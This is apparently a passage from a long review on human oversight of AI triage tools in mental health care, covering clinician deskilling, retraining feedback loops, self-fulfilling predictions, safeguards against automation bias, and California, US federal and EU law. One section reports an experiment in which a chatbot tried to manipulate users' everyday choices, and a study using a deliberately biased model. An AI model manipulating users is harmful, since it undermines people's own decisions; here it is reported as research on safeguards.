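Van Zyl treats the Polish study as the clearest real-world evidence of deskilling, and extends it to psychologists only conditionally. Sánchez reviewed evidence on doctors in all specialties, but did not include the Norwegian trial. The only direct evidence of deskilling in that review came from the Polish study, and Sánchez classed it as an early signal. Neither cites a measurement of deskilling in mental health. One may exist, but for now the case that triage tools erode clinicians' skills rests largely on analogy.

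Such a loss would be hard to measure. In the invented service, clinicians' ordinary questions identify 40% of the patients who will attempt suicide. If this fell to 32%, a relative loss about as large as the Polish one, researchers would need about 560 attempts before the tool's introduction and 560 after to have an 80% chance of detecting it. At 50 attempts per 10,000 patients, that means about 112,000 patients in each period. A more practical test would be to have clinicians interview actors playing patients every year, without seeing a score, and to check what they ask and miss.

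Clinicians are not very good at combining facts into a prediction, so patients may lose little if a model takes over that task and clinicians lose the skill. A decline in interviewing skill would be more serious, because models like those at Mass General Brigham rely on what clinicians find out.

Trainees are most at risk, because a senior clinician can probably recover a neglected skill more easily than a trainee can learn it for the first time. Van Zyl worries about interns who accept the software's diagnosis without examining the patient thoroughly. A service that cuts its triage staff, as Kaiser did, also leaves trainees with fewer experienced colleagues to learn from.

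Clinicians might also learn from using a tool. Pedersen and colleagues expected their doctors to keep some of the improvement after the AI was removed. The less experienced doctors found more polyps at the end than at the beginning, but their patients were also older by then, and the difference almost disappeared after adjustment (odds ratio 1.03, 95% confidence interval 0.79 to 1.34). Three of those seven doctors performed 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase, so the trial could easily have missed a modest gain.

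Doctors should be able to learn well from colonoscopy markers, since the marker shows where to look and the doctor can check the spot at once. A suicide flag identifies a patient but doesn't show what the clinician has overlooked, and most flagged patients will not attempt suicide. Clinicians could learn more from flags that came with reasons. For example, a clinician who keeps seeing people with newly diagnosed cancer on the REACH VET list might start asking other cancer patients about suicide, including those the model has not flagged.

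### When a model is retrained on patients it has helped

Developers retrain models because patients, treatments and record-keeping change. The new data, however, also reflect what staff did in response to the old model.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a model flags 100 patients who each have a 10% risk of attempting suicide within a year under ordinary care. Staff follow them up, which halves the risk, so 5 attempt suicide instead of 10. The developers then retrain the model on that year's records, in which patients like these have a risk of 5%. If the threshold for flagging is 8%, the new model does not flag them. Staff stop the follow-up, and the risk returns to 10%.

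| Year | Risk learned from the previous year's records | Flagged? | Attempts per 100 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | Yes | 5 |
| 2 | 5% | No | 10 |
| 3 | 10% | Yes | 5 |

With yearly retraining, these patients get help every other year. Adding an equal number of records from before the follow-up began would not prevent the mistake in year 2, because the average risk would be 7.5%, still below the threshold.

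The model retrained in year 2 describes its data correctly, but it estimates the risk of patients who receive follow-up, and staff need to know what that risk would be without it. Adding follow-up as an input does not solve this if every flagged patient received it, because the data then contain no similar patients who went without.

The first REACH VET model avoided the problem because its developers used data from before the programme and the VA then left the weights unchanged. Its successor's developers used data from 2016 to 2019, and the programme was running for most of that time. The distortion is probably small, because the list covers one patient in a thousand and the programme's measured effect was modest. It would matter more in a service that flagged 5% of its patients and treated them very effectively.

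### Patients whose records stay thin

Patients who score below the threshold can get stuck there. For example, two women may both have had suicidal thoughts for months. The model flags one after an emergency visit, so a clinician asks her about suicide and records her answer, which keeps her score high. Nobody asks the other woman, so her record stays nearly empty and the model gives her a low score again the next month.

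Retraining can make this worse if attempts also go unrecorded. Suppose 20 of 1,000 unflagged patients attempt suicide in a year, but staff learn of only 10 because they seldom ask. A model trained on those records will put the group's risk at 1% instead of 2%, and it will appear to have been right about the 10 people whose attempts nobody recorded. Closer questioning of flagged patients has the opposite effect, since staff record more of their attempts. That may offset some of the apparent fall in risk from successful follow-up, but there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel.

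Something similar may already happen without a model. At GGzE, staff seemed to complete the suicide questionnaire mainly for patients who already worried them, and using a score could turn that habit into a rule.

Sánchez describes an example from general medicine, in which Obermeyer and colleagues examined an algorithm that used past health spending as a measure of illness. The health system had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the algorithm selected too few Black patients for extra care. In a simulation that used a direct measure of illness instead, Black patients' share of those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The algorithm did not create the original inequality, but patients who miss out on extra care because of low past spending may also have low spending in the next set of data.

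### Accurate models that do harm

Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, show mathematically that a model can harm patients without predicting any worse. They call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises once clinicians use it to decide on treatment, and harmful if a group of patients then does worse than before.

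In their hypothetical example, a hospital wants to give radiotherapy to fewer dying cancer patients because of its side effects. It uses a model to reserve the treatment for those likely to live longest, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds it from the patients who would have benefited. They die sooner, as the model predicted, so its predictions look as accurate as before.

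The same could happen in talking therapy. Suppose a service gives therapy to 200 people. Of the 100 with a good outlook, 60 recover, and of the 100 with a poor outlook, 40 do. Because it is short of therapists, the service starts to offer therapy only to people with a good outlook, and only 10 of those with a poor outlook recover without it. The table compares this with the suicide model in the retraining example before retraining, assuming that the service also has 900 unflagged patients with a 1% risk.

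| How the service uses the model | AUC before | AUC after | Effect on patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra follow-up for the 100 at highest risk of suicide | 0.72 | 0.63 | 5 fewer attempts |
| No therapy for the 100 with the poorest outlook | 0.60 | 0.77 | 30 fewer recoveries |

A manager who judged the models by their AUC would drop the one that prevents suicide attempts and keep the one that deprives people of therapy. Unlike the second model, StratCare's algorithm recommended more intensive treatment for people with a poor outlook.

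A falling AUC can also reflect harm to patients. If a service that used to treat everyone starts turning away people with low risk scores, and treatment had been keeping those people well, more of them will come to harm and the AUC will fall. A change in AUC is therefore hard to interpret without knowing who received care before and after it.

Checking calibration, which means comparing predicted risks with actual outcomes, has a similar difficulty. The suicide model predicted 10 attempts among its flagged patients, and 5 occurred. The follow-up explains the difference, but the model appears to overestimate the risk. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model that is well calibrated both before and after clinicians start using it either did not change who got treatment or changed treatment only for people on whom it had no effect.

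Their proofs cover a very simple case, in which patients differ in a single yes-or-no characteristic and clinicians previously treated either everyone or no one. In their simulations, harmful self-fulfilling models appeared without unusually large treatment effects, but they did not study a real service. They prefer to check a model with a trial that gives it to some randomly chosen clinicians and not to others, then compares the outcomes of the two groups' patients.

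### Why over-reliance becomes harder to detect

Having a second clinician reassess patients without the score can reveal over-reliance only if she can assess them unaided. She may have lost that skill after several years of using the tool, or may never have learned it because she trained with the tool.

In the invented service, second clinicians with intact skills would find about 11 of the 28 patients the model misses. If their skill fell by half, they would find only about 6. The service would then see fewer disagreements between these clinicians and the model, and might conclude that the model had improved.

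Clinicians' notes, which held some information that REACH VET lacked, can also lose their independence from the model's scores. If clinicians begin to write "low risk" because the screen shows a low score, a model trained on their notes will partly repeat an earlier model's output, and its agreement with the clinicians will wrongly look like independent confirmation.

The Polish researchers could look for a loss of skill because they had detection rates from before the AI was introduced, and the centres still did some procedures without it. A mental health service won't be able to make this comparison if it starts giving all its clinicians the algorithm's scores on the same day, without first measuring how well they assess patients unaided.

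## Ways to keep clinical judgment in the decision, and how well they work

Some safeguards change what clinicians see and when they see it, and others are rules for the whole service. Researchers have tested how clinicians respond to explanations, displays of uncertainty and the wording of advice, but the best-known test of prompts that make people think again seems to have used lay people. Service rules, such as asking clinicians why they overrode the software, have less evidence to support them. Strong and colleagues found that researchers often discuss accountability and patient safety but rarely evaluate them.

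### Explanations

An explanation shows a clinician which facts most influenced a prediction. This should help her reject, for example, a flag based on three emergency visits for kidney stones. But an explanation can also make an algorithm's wrong advice more convincing, as seemed to happen when clinicians were choosing antidepressants.

Of the 53 studies in Strong and colleagues' review that dealt with explanations or displays of uncertainty, 38 reported better understanding or more accurate diagnosis. In 22, some formats added mental effort or made people rely too much on the AI. A few studies found both.

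Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025), in *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, showed ten Italian hospital doctors the records of ten Covid patients each. Each record came with a prediction of whether the patient needed a hospital bed or could go home, and three kinds of explanation for it. Half of the predictions were wrong, and the doctors knew that some would be. They still agreed with 86% of all the predictions on average. Even if they accepted every correct prediction, they must have accepted at least 36 of the 50 wrong ones, or 72%.

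This probably looks worse than it was. A prediction counted as wrong if it differed from what the hospital had done with the patient during the pandemic, and the hospital may have made mistakes too. Most of the wrong predictions also seem to have been about borderline patients, and each doctor saw them after five correct ones. Every prediction came with an explanation, and no doctor recorded a decision before seeing it, so the study can't show that explanations caused the agreement. It does suggest that explanations are a weak defence against wrong advice.

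The doctors preferred the simplest explanation, a ranked list of the facts that pushed the prediction towards hospital or home. Two doctors who thought aloud as they worked spent about 17 seconds per patient on this list and more than 30 on a set of if-then rules. They spent over a minute on all three explanations together, and each still agreed with 90% of the predictions.

Explanations may be more useful when people ignore good advice. Hildt (2025), in *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, describes a randomised trial in Copenhagen in which software analysed emergency calls and alerted dispatchers to possible cardiac arrests. The software recognised more arrests than the dispatchers did, and faster, but its alerts did not significantly increase the number they identified. Dispatchers tended to ignore the alerts, possibly because the software did not explain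 them. But it also raised many false alarms, and nobody studied why the dispatchers ignored it, so explanations might not have helped.

### Recording a judgment before seeing the score

A triage nurse could assess a caller, choose a level of care and save her choice before the software shows its recommendation. If the two differed, she would review the case again. Saving her choice first makes her form a view that can contradict the software and prevents the score from becoming her starting point. *Suicide Risk Assessments*, a critique of risk rating, warns that an early "high risk" label can anchor later decisions about a patient and carry more weight than it deserves.

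The family doctors who used a cancer calculator worked in this order, but the researchers had no comparison group that saw the score first. In radiology, software can similarly act as a second reader of images. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* reports that emergency specialists improved by 42.6 points on subtle cases of collapsed lung with this help. Experienced doctors can evidently gain a lot from a second opinion, at least when they can check it against the image.

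The main drawback is the extra time, because the nurse has to finish her own assessment even when it would have matched the software's. She may also stick to her first answer despite good advice, as the more confident family doctors tended to do.

In *MDEF-AI*, a theoretical paper, Karraz and Shahin (2026) argue that forcing clinicians to think may not help when the software raises no alert, because clinicians treat the absence of an alert as reassurance and there is no recommendation for a safeguard to interrupt. This is true of a prompt that appears only with an alert, but a rule that clinicians must record a judgment about every patient would also cover patients without a flag. Applying that rule at every medication review would take a lot of time, though a single required question about suicidal thoughts would take much less than a full assessment.

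### Prompts that force a second thought

Researchers use the term "cognitive forcing" for measures that interrupt quick, habitual thinking. These include recording a judgment before seeing the advice, delaying the advice, and asking why it might be wrong. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), the idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation, where staff use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs".

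*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) compared three "forcing" designs, meant to make people think about an AI's advice, with two simple types of explanation and with no AI. The 199 participants were apparently lay people. They accepted wrong advice significantly less often with the forcing designs than with the explanations. People who enjoy mental effort benefited more, so such designs may do least for the staff who most need them.

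Participants gave their lowest ratings to the designs that worked best, according to *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024). A service that lets its staff choose the prompt they like best could therefore end up with the least effective one.

Later results have been less encouraging. In 2023, Maslej and colleagues noted that nobody had explored how forcing might affect decisions in psychiatric care. Maslej, Shrika Vejandla and others later studied forcing and biased AI advice in decisions about mental health emergencies. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites the study as evidence that forcing can fail to reduce the effect of biased advice. It is unclear whether the study's participants were clinicians. *Who Does What?*, a review of the roles people give to language models, also cites research in which forcing made automation bias worse.

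*AI Watchdog* describes another experiment, in which 150 people made everyday choices, such as booking a hotel, with a chatbot that tried to manipulate them. When they received no warning, they followed the chatbot's steering 71.7% of the time. A short warning at the moment of manipulation reduced this to 53.7%. When participants also had to write a reply to the warning, the figure was 63.0%, which was not significantly different from either of the others, so the experiment does not show that writing a reply made the warning more or less effective.

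In the experiment where the warning succeeded, a second program detected the manipulation and warned people when to be careful. A triage service could not copy this directly, because it would need to know which risk scores are wrong. It can, however, warn clinicians when errors are more likely, such as when a patient's record is nearly empty.

### Showing uncertainty

A risk score is a probability, but it may be much more reliable for one patient than for another. Suppose two patients both have a score of 2%. One has ten years of records, and the plausible range for her risk is 1.5% to 2.5%. The other registered last month, and his range is 0.3% to 9%. A clinician who sees only "2%" has no reason to look more closely at the second patient.

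Lester, Rowell and colleagues (2025) tested such a display in a randomised trial with 30 American pharmacists, reported in *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making*. Each pharmacist compared 200 photographs of filled pill bottles with reference pictures, and had help from AI for half of the photographs. For 15 pharmacists, the AI showed only whether features such as colour and shape matched. The other 15 also saw a chart of how certain the model was. The researchers deliberately made 21% of the AI's advice wrong.

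| AI advice | Correct decisions without the chart | Correct decisions with the chart |
|---|---|---|
| Rightly approves the bottle | 99.2% | 94.1% |
| Rightly rejects the bottle | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| Wrongly approves the bottle | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| Wrongly rejects the bottle | 81.2% | 86.2% |
| All advice | 94.2% | 93.1% |

Lester and colleagues conclude that a chart showing the AI's uncertainty protected pharmacists from its advice to approve the wrong drug. But each pharmacist saw only two bottles for which the AI gave that advice, so the comparison is between 25 correct decisions out of 30 with the chart and 23 without it. Pharmacists with the chart generally worked faster but were slightly less accurate overall. They rejected about 46 more of the 900 correct bottles that the AI had approved, though those mistakes would only lead to an unnecessary second check.

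The pharmacists could settle any doubt by looking at the pills again. A clinician who saw a wide range around a suicide score would have to make a phone call or hold a longer interview, which takes more time. Leroy and colleagues plan to show the uncertainty in their autism software's results, which should provide a test closer to mental health triage.

### Describing a risk instead of recommending an action

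Software can flag a patient as being at increased risk or recommend what the clinician should do. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022) compared these two approaches in an experiment with 438 clinicians and 516 other people. Participants read eight summaries of calls to a fictional crisis line, each about a man in a mental health emergency. For each call, they had to send medical help, or call the police if they thought the man might become violent. The researchers randomly varied the man's race and whether the summary identified him as Muslim.

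Some participants received advice from a language model that the researchers had trained to favour calling the police for Black or Muslim men. The advice either recommended an action or flagged a risk of violence. The table gives the clinicians' odds ratios for calling the police, where 1 means no difference.

| Advice | Black man, compared with white | Muslim man, compared with religion not mentioned | Model suggested police, compared with not |
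|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.84 | 0.85 | – |
| Biased recommendation | 1.54 | 1.49 | 2.82 |
| Biased flag | 1.12 | 0.79 | 0.87 |

Clinicians followed the biased recommendations but not the biased flags. This is the strongest evidence for any safeguard here, because the study was large, with 80 or more clinicians in most groups, and the decisions concerned mental health. The effect on racial disparity is less certain, since chance could explain the difference between 1.54 and 1.12.

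Flags also seem to make good advice less influential. When the model was unbiased, its recommendations to call the police had an odds ratio of 2.74, compared with 1.57 for its flags. The biased model also suggested calling the police more often, so clinicians may have ignored its flags because there were too many.

Suicide scores usually describe a risk already, so switching from recommendations to descriptions would matter more for intake tools. These could report "moderate symptoms of depression, suicide not assessed" instead of recommending a class. *Owning Decisions*, a philosophical paper, argues that descriptive systems leave more of the value judgment to a person but can still favour certain goals. For instance, someone has to decide which events to flag.

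*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) proposes that systems help people evaluate the hypotheses they are considering instead of giving them recommendations. A triage clinician might ask the system which parts of the record support urgent care and which support a routine appointment. She would still choose which options to examine, but she would need time to do so.

### What an independent assessment costs

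In a hypothetical clinic, 600 people are waiting for triage and clinicians have 30 hours a week to do it. If they spend 3 minutes checking each person's score, they can process all 600 in one week. If they instead spend 15 minutes on an independent assessment of each person, they can process 120 a week, and the last group waits until week five.

Counting staff time alone, the full assessments take 120 hours more than the quick check. If each wrong decision wastes only a one-hour appointment, clinicians would have to catch 120 more errors, or one more for every five patients, to make up that time.

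But wrong decisions and waiting can both do far more harm than that. The full assessments add an average of two weeks of waiting per person compared with the quick check, or 1,200 weeks in total. How many extra errors they must catch to justify the added wait depends on how bad an error is compared with a week's wait.

| One wrong decision is as bad as | Extra errors the full assessments must catch | Share of the 600 patients |
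|---|---|---|
| 10 weeks of waiting | 120 | 20% |
| 50 weeks of waiting | 24 | 4% |
| 200 weeks of waiting | 6 | 1% |

If the quick check leaves 3% of decisions wrong, full assessments can catch at most 18 errors. They would then not be worth the delay in the middle row, even if they were perfect, but could easily be worth it in the last row. A single average also hides differences between people, because a five-week wait may be harmless for one person and fatal for another.

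The check may take longer than 3 minutes. Strong and colleagues describe "hidden work" that clinicians do when they use AI, such as resolving disagreements, dealing with false alarms and documenting their reasons. If the check takes 6 minutes, the clinic can process only 300 people in the first week.

### Models that pass hard cases to a person

A service can save some of this time by letting the software abstain, meaning it gives no recommendation and passes the case to a clinician. The simplest rule is to abstain when the model's confidence is low or the record contains too little information. A more complicated system can use past cases to predict when a clinician is likely to do better than the model.

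Suppose the software in the example passes the fifth of cases it picks as hardest to clinicians for a full assessment, and they give everyone else the quick check. This takes 54 hours, compared with 30 for quick checks alone and 150 for full assessments of everyone. If that fifth contains 60% of the errors, clinicians have a chance to catch most of them in about a third of the time that full assessments of everyone would take, but it would contain only 20% if the software picked no better than chance.

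The software can abstain only on the basis of information it has. It might pass a woman who has just moved to the area to a clinician because her record is empty, but not a man with a full record whose wife left him last week. Clinicians may also assume that the cases the software keeps are safe. A service should therefore also give full assessments to a random sample of those cases, to check whether the errors are concentrated in the ones it passes on. It is not yet known whether abstaining works in mental health triage.

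### Rules for flags, overrides and access to clinicians

Of the 140 studies Strong and colleagues reviewed, 11 proposed ways to contest or override AI advice and 6 proposed recording how the advice had influenced decisions. These were suggestions for safer design, so the counts are not evidence that such measures protect patients.

A service can use scores only to flag patients for extra care, so that nobody loses care because of a low score. The REACH VET evaluation gives some support to adding care, but it compared care with and without the programme and did not test this approach against using scores to decide who gets care. The service also needs to set aside hours for flagged patients, so that the extra calls do not take time from everyone else.

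A right to reach a clinician protects people whom an intake system misdirects only if they recognize the mistake and have the energy to object. Someone who feels hopeless may accept a referral to an app without complaint. A safer service would offer everyone a clinician on the results page and phone people whose answers suggest danger. The service could then count how many people ask for a clinician, how long they wait, and how often the clinician changes the referral.

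A clinician can still make an independent assessment after software has collected the patient's history. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a randomised trial in which some patients talked to a chatbot before seeing a specialist. The researchers could not reliably distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who did not, which suggests that the doctors were not simply copying its assessment. But doctors who had the chatbot's help may still have asked fewer questions, and the notes could also have been similar because the chatbot's information made little difference.

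Asking clinicians for a reason when they override the software could reveal facts that the model lacks, such as a recent bereavement. But it also makes agreeing quicker than disagreeing, so a tired clinician with ten callers waiting may accept a doubtful recommendation to avoid writing a reason. The service could limit the reason to a few words and also ask for one in a random tenth of the cases where clinicians agree. Clinicians may still avoid overrides for fear of blame unless the law or their employer protects them.

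### Measuring whether staff still check

A service can measure how often clinicians catch wrong scores by planting records of invented patients whose scores are deliberately wrong. Airports similarly insert images of weapons into scans of passengers' bags. Some of the invented patients should have falsely low scores or no flag, because false alarms alone won't reveal omission errors, in which clinicians overlook a patient the algorithm missed.

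Small numbers of test cases can show how well a team catches errors but give only a very rough estimate for one clinician. If a clinician catches 7 errors out of 10, the 95% confidence interval for her true rate runs from about 35% to 93%, compared with about 60% to 79% for a team that catches 70 out of 100. At 15 minutes each, those 100 cases take 25 hours that staff could have spent on real patients. Staff may also recognise the invented patients and check them more carefully than usual.

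Researchers can measure checking in more detail. *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists* describes a trial that used an eye tracker to record where pharmacists looked during 200 checks. A clinic is unlikely to track clinicians' eyes every day, but it could do so with actors playing patients before it introduces a tool.

Finally, a service can review the cases of unflagged patients who later came to harm. Karraz and Shahin point out that when a clinician misses a danger because the software did not flag it, the incident looks like an ordinary human mistake. Reviewers therefore need to know what was on the screen at the time and whether the clinician asked about suicide.

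Reviewers who know that a patient attempted suicide will find warning signs that were much less obvious beforehand. In the invented service, 28 unflagged patients attempt suicide every 90 days. To reduce this bias, the service could mix their records with those of 28 similar patients who came to no harm, cut off every record before the outcome, and ask reviewers what the clinician should have done. At an hour per record, this would take 56 hours a quarter. The service would also need to check death records, because it may never hear about some suicides.

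## Who must decide, and who is liable: law and clinical guidance

Most of these safeguards are optional for services because few laws require them. English clinical guidance discourages prediction, while American lawmakers have mostly accepted it and argued about who must review predictions and who is liable when they fail.

### Guidance on predicting suicide

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) writes clinical guidelines for the health service in England. In its current guideline on self-harm, NG225, published in 2022, NICE advises staff not to use risk assessment tools and scales to predict suicide or repeated self-harm, or to decide whom to treat or discharge. It also advises against sorting patients into low, medium and high risk for these purposes, so clinicians should not replace a tool's prediction with a rough one of their own.

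Staff should assess what the person needs and how to keep them safe, and write a risk formulation, which explains what has put the person in danger and what might help. This keeps the part of clinical judgment that depends on talking to the patient and drops prediction, which clinicians do badly.

In its 2025 guidance for mental health services, *Staying safe from suicide*, NHS England similarly asks practitioners to stop relying on risk categories and to work with patients to understand and manage their safety.

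NICE guidelines are not law, though a service that refused someone treatment because of a low score would have trouble defending its decision. Their advice against prediction makes no exception for flags that only add care, so read literally it would rule out a programme like REACH VET. The case against using scores to withhold care is much stronger, because the models miss so many of the people who come to harm. StratCare's algorithm differs in that it predicts recovery from depression rather than self-harm.

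In the law funding the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) for fiscal 2026, Congress encouraged the department to use predictive modelling for suicide prevention and provided $698 million for prevention programmes, according to *Congress Pushes VA to Expand Use of AI to Flag Suicide Risk*. At a hearing, Representative Nikki Budzinski pressed VA officials to promise that AI would never replace human intervention. One replied that he knew of no current plans to use AI "as a treatment device instead of providers". That answer did not address who decides which veterans get treatment.

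### California's new duty to preserve judgment

On 30 September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two bills that affect triage, AB 1979 and SB 503, and vetoed two others, AB 2575 and SB 903. The signed bills take effect on 1 January 2027.

KALW's *This bill could put limits on AI in healthcare* (2026) reported that AB 1979, sponsored by the California Nurses Association, would give a doctor or nurse the final say in a patient's care. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026), is weaker. It requires hospitals, clinics and medical practices to take "reasonable steps" to ensure that a licensed provider "retains the ability to exercise independent professional judgment" when clinical decision support informs care. A clinician who can override the software arguably retains that ability even if, with three minutes per patient, she never has time to use it.

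Lawmakers had considered a stricter duty. According to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026), the April version of the bill required providers to ensure that no clinical decision was based solely on a system's output. It also required a licensed professional to exercise independent judgment when approving a decision based on that output. By July, according to a later analysis by the board, the bill contained the weaker wording about keeping the ability to exercise that judgment.

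The law does clearly cover triage by AI. Its definition of clinical decision support includes AI systems that help with decisions about the "timing of care", as well as diagnosis and treatment. It also forbids these providers to use AI to do either of two things:

- perform independently a clinical function that the law reserves for licensed professionals;
- direct, guide, supervise or instruct unlicensed staff in performing such a function.

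The second ban could matter most for phone triage, because it stops a provider from getting around the first by having an unlicensed person read out the software's decision. The professional licensing boards are mainly responsible for enforcement. They can seek a court order when a violation amounts to practising without a licence, but the section on clinical judgment does not give patients a new right to sue.

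### What remains unsettled for scripts and questionnaires

It is still unclear whether AB 1979 covers systems like the ones in the Kaiser complaints, where operators follow a script and an online form recommends care.

A provider could argue that its tool is not AI. California law generally defines AI as a system that can "infer from the input it receives how to generate outputs". A chatbot that interprets a patient's free-text answers fits that description, but a fixed scoring rule probably does not, because somebody wrote it in advance. A provider might therefore escape the law by replacing a good model with a cruder rule, even though its patients would be no more likely to speak to a clinician.

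People may also disagree about whether the task requires a licence. AB 1979 does not list the tasks that require one, so the answer depends on other laws. California's rules on timely access to care already let a health plan's unlicensed staff ask callers questions on behalf of a licensed colleague, but the staff may not use the answers to assess callers or decide when they need to be seen. This supports the view that choosing between an app and an urgent appointment requires a licence. A provider might reply that its software only offers options and that the patient chooses.

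AB 1979 exempts appointment booking and preparation for visits, but only to the extent that the software can do them without a professional licence. This does not settle where clerical work ends and triage begins. An operator who asks about suicidal thoughts before booking a routine appointment is doing clerical work if the urgency has already been decided, but something closer to triage if she uses the answers to decide it.

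The law also names health facilities, clinics and medical practices but not health plans. Kaiser combines an insurer with hospitals and medical groups, so whether the law applies could depend on which of them runs the form. The duty to preserve judgment applies to a licensed provider's "care of a patient", so if the software sends someone to a class and no clinician ever takes the case, there may be no judgment to preserve. Then only the two bans could apply, and only if the tool is AI and the task requires a licence.

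### The vetoed rule on AI triage

SB 903 would have settled whether triage needs a licensed professional, at least in psychotherapy, by requiring one to review and approve any triage done by AI. The bill's final text, available in GovBuddy's *SB 903* (2026), defines triage or screening as assessing a person's symptoms to determine the urgency, nature or appropriate level of their need for psychotherapy.

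SB 903 would still have allowed AI to give patients a standard questionnaire, add up the score and send it to a professional, provided the AI did not use the score to judge how urgently they needed care. An AI system could not have referred someone with a depression score of 14 to an app without a clinician's prior approval. But the bill used the same definition of AI as the others, so it might not have covered a fixed scoring rule either.

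The state Senate passed an earlier version 39–0, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 903 (Padilla)* (2026). Newsom objected that the final bill would "limit a clinician's use of tools", partly by "requiring routine screening determinations to receive direct approval", as quoted in The National Law Review's *AI in Psychotherapy* (2026). He invited a narrower version, and the bill's author, Senator Steve Padilla, said he would reintroduce it.

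The objection has some force, because in the hypothetical clinic with 600 people waiting, even a three-minute check of each one would take 30 hours. The bill also did not define "review and approval", so a hurried clinician might have complied by clicking a button without making an independent assessment. Still, some routine screening decisions send suicidal people to the wrong service, and a clinician who has to approve them at least has a chance to notice.

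In 2025, Illinois passed the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, which has the same name as SB 903. Therapists there may not let AI make independent therapeutic decisions or conduct therapeutic communication with clients. They may use it to draft recommendations and treatment plans if a licensed professional reviews and approves them. The law does not appear to address triage separately, so a service might argue that choosing a patient's first appointment is administrative work.

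Illinois also bars therapists from using AI to detect emotions or mental states, and The National Law Review notes that a professional's approval does not lift this ban. The ban might prevent a service from using software that searches notes for signs of suicidal thinking, even if the software only prompts a clinician to ask about it. Such a rule would protect patients from software errors about their mental state, but it could also remove a useful prompt that supplements the clinician's judgment.

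Other states set different limits. Colorado and Maine let AI produce therapeutic recommendations if a clinician approves them, while Nevada generally lets psychotherapists use AI only for administrative purposes.

### Discrimination and medical device rules

SB 503, the other law Newsom signed, concerns discriminatory bias, not automation bias. According to GovBuddy's *SB 503* (2026), a "biased impact" includes reduced access to care, or worse care or outcomes, because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex. Developers must make reasonable efforts to identify and reduce foreseeable risks of biased impacts. They must also tell providers what data they trained the system on, how representative the data were and how they tested the system. Providers must monitor the system and take reasonable steps to reduce the risks.

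This could help a service discover that a model works badly for women or ethnic minorities. But clinicians can follow a model's errors even when it treats all groups equally, and the law does not require anyone to check for this.

Whether clinicians can check the software matters more in federal device law. Under a 2016 statute, some clinical decision support software does not count as a medical device. To qualify, the software must support a health professional and let her independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she does not rely mainly on them. In 2022, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cited automation bias as a reason to interpret this exemption narrowly, especially for urgent decisions.

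In January 2026, the FDA relaxed its guidance to allow more software to give a single recommendation without facing device requirements, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. A clinician must still be able to review the basis for the recommendation, but she may be less likely to consider alternatives if the software shows her only one option. An online form that advises patients directly does not qualify for this exemption, because its user is not a health professional. The FDA may still choose not to regulate the form, as it does with many low-risk health tools.

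### Automation bias in European law

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act (2024) requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, override them and "remain aware" of "automation bias", the tendency to rely on them too much. Organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

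Making staff aware of automation bias may do little to prevent it, since training did not prevent it in the research Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed. The requirement that staff have authority to override may be more useful, because clinicians can cite it when a manager objects.

The Act's list of high-risk uses includes "emergency healthcare patient triage systems". This plainly covers software that decides who is seen first in an emergency department, including people in a mental health crisis. It does not obviously cover a routine intake form for anxiety. Such a form could still be high-risk if a public authority uses it to decide who is eligible for health services, or if it is a medical device that an outside body has to assess. European device rules require outside assessment for most software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment.

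These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force in July delayed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Until the relevant date, a European service can introduce a triage system without meeting Article 14.

### The liability bind

Courts in negligence cases usually ask whether the clinician acted as a reasonably careful clinician would have, but they have had little occasion to decide what that means for a suicide-risk score. A clinician who follows a wrong score may have to explain why she trusted it over the patient in front of her. If she overrides a correct one, the patient's lawyer can use it as dated evidence that she was warned.

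Hindsight makes the second risk worse. In the hypothetical service where 4% of flagged patients attempt suicide, most flagged patients whom a clinician decides not to admit will make no attempt, but a court will hear only about the cases where a patient did.

Experiments with mock jurors suggest that clinicians are right to worry about liability. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) describes a study in which about 2,000 American adults read a short case about a doctor whose choice of drug dose harmed a patient. An AI had recommended either the standard dose or an unusual one, and the doctor had accepted or rejected its advice. Accepting advice to give standard care lowered the doctor's risk of blame, but rejecting advice to give unusual care did not lower it as much. The results give doctors some reason to follow AI advice.

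*Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein et al., 2025) tested cases in which a radiologist had missed something on a scan, which in one case was bleeding in the brain.

| What jurors learned about the AI | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56.3% |
| The AI also missed the bleeding | 50.0% |
| The AI found the bleeding | 72.9% |
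| The AI found it, and jurors learned how often its alarms were false | 48.8% |

Overriding a correct AI result made the radiologist look much worse. Agreeing with a wrong result did not clearly protect the radiologist, since chance could explain the difference between 50.0% and 56.3%. Information about false alarms made overriding look less bad in this case, which could matter for suicide flags, since most of them are false alarms.

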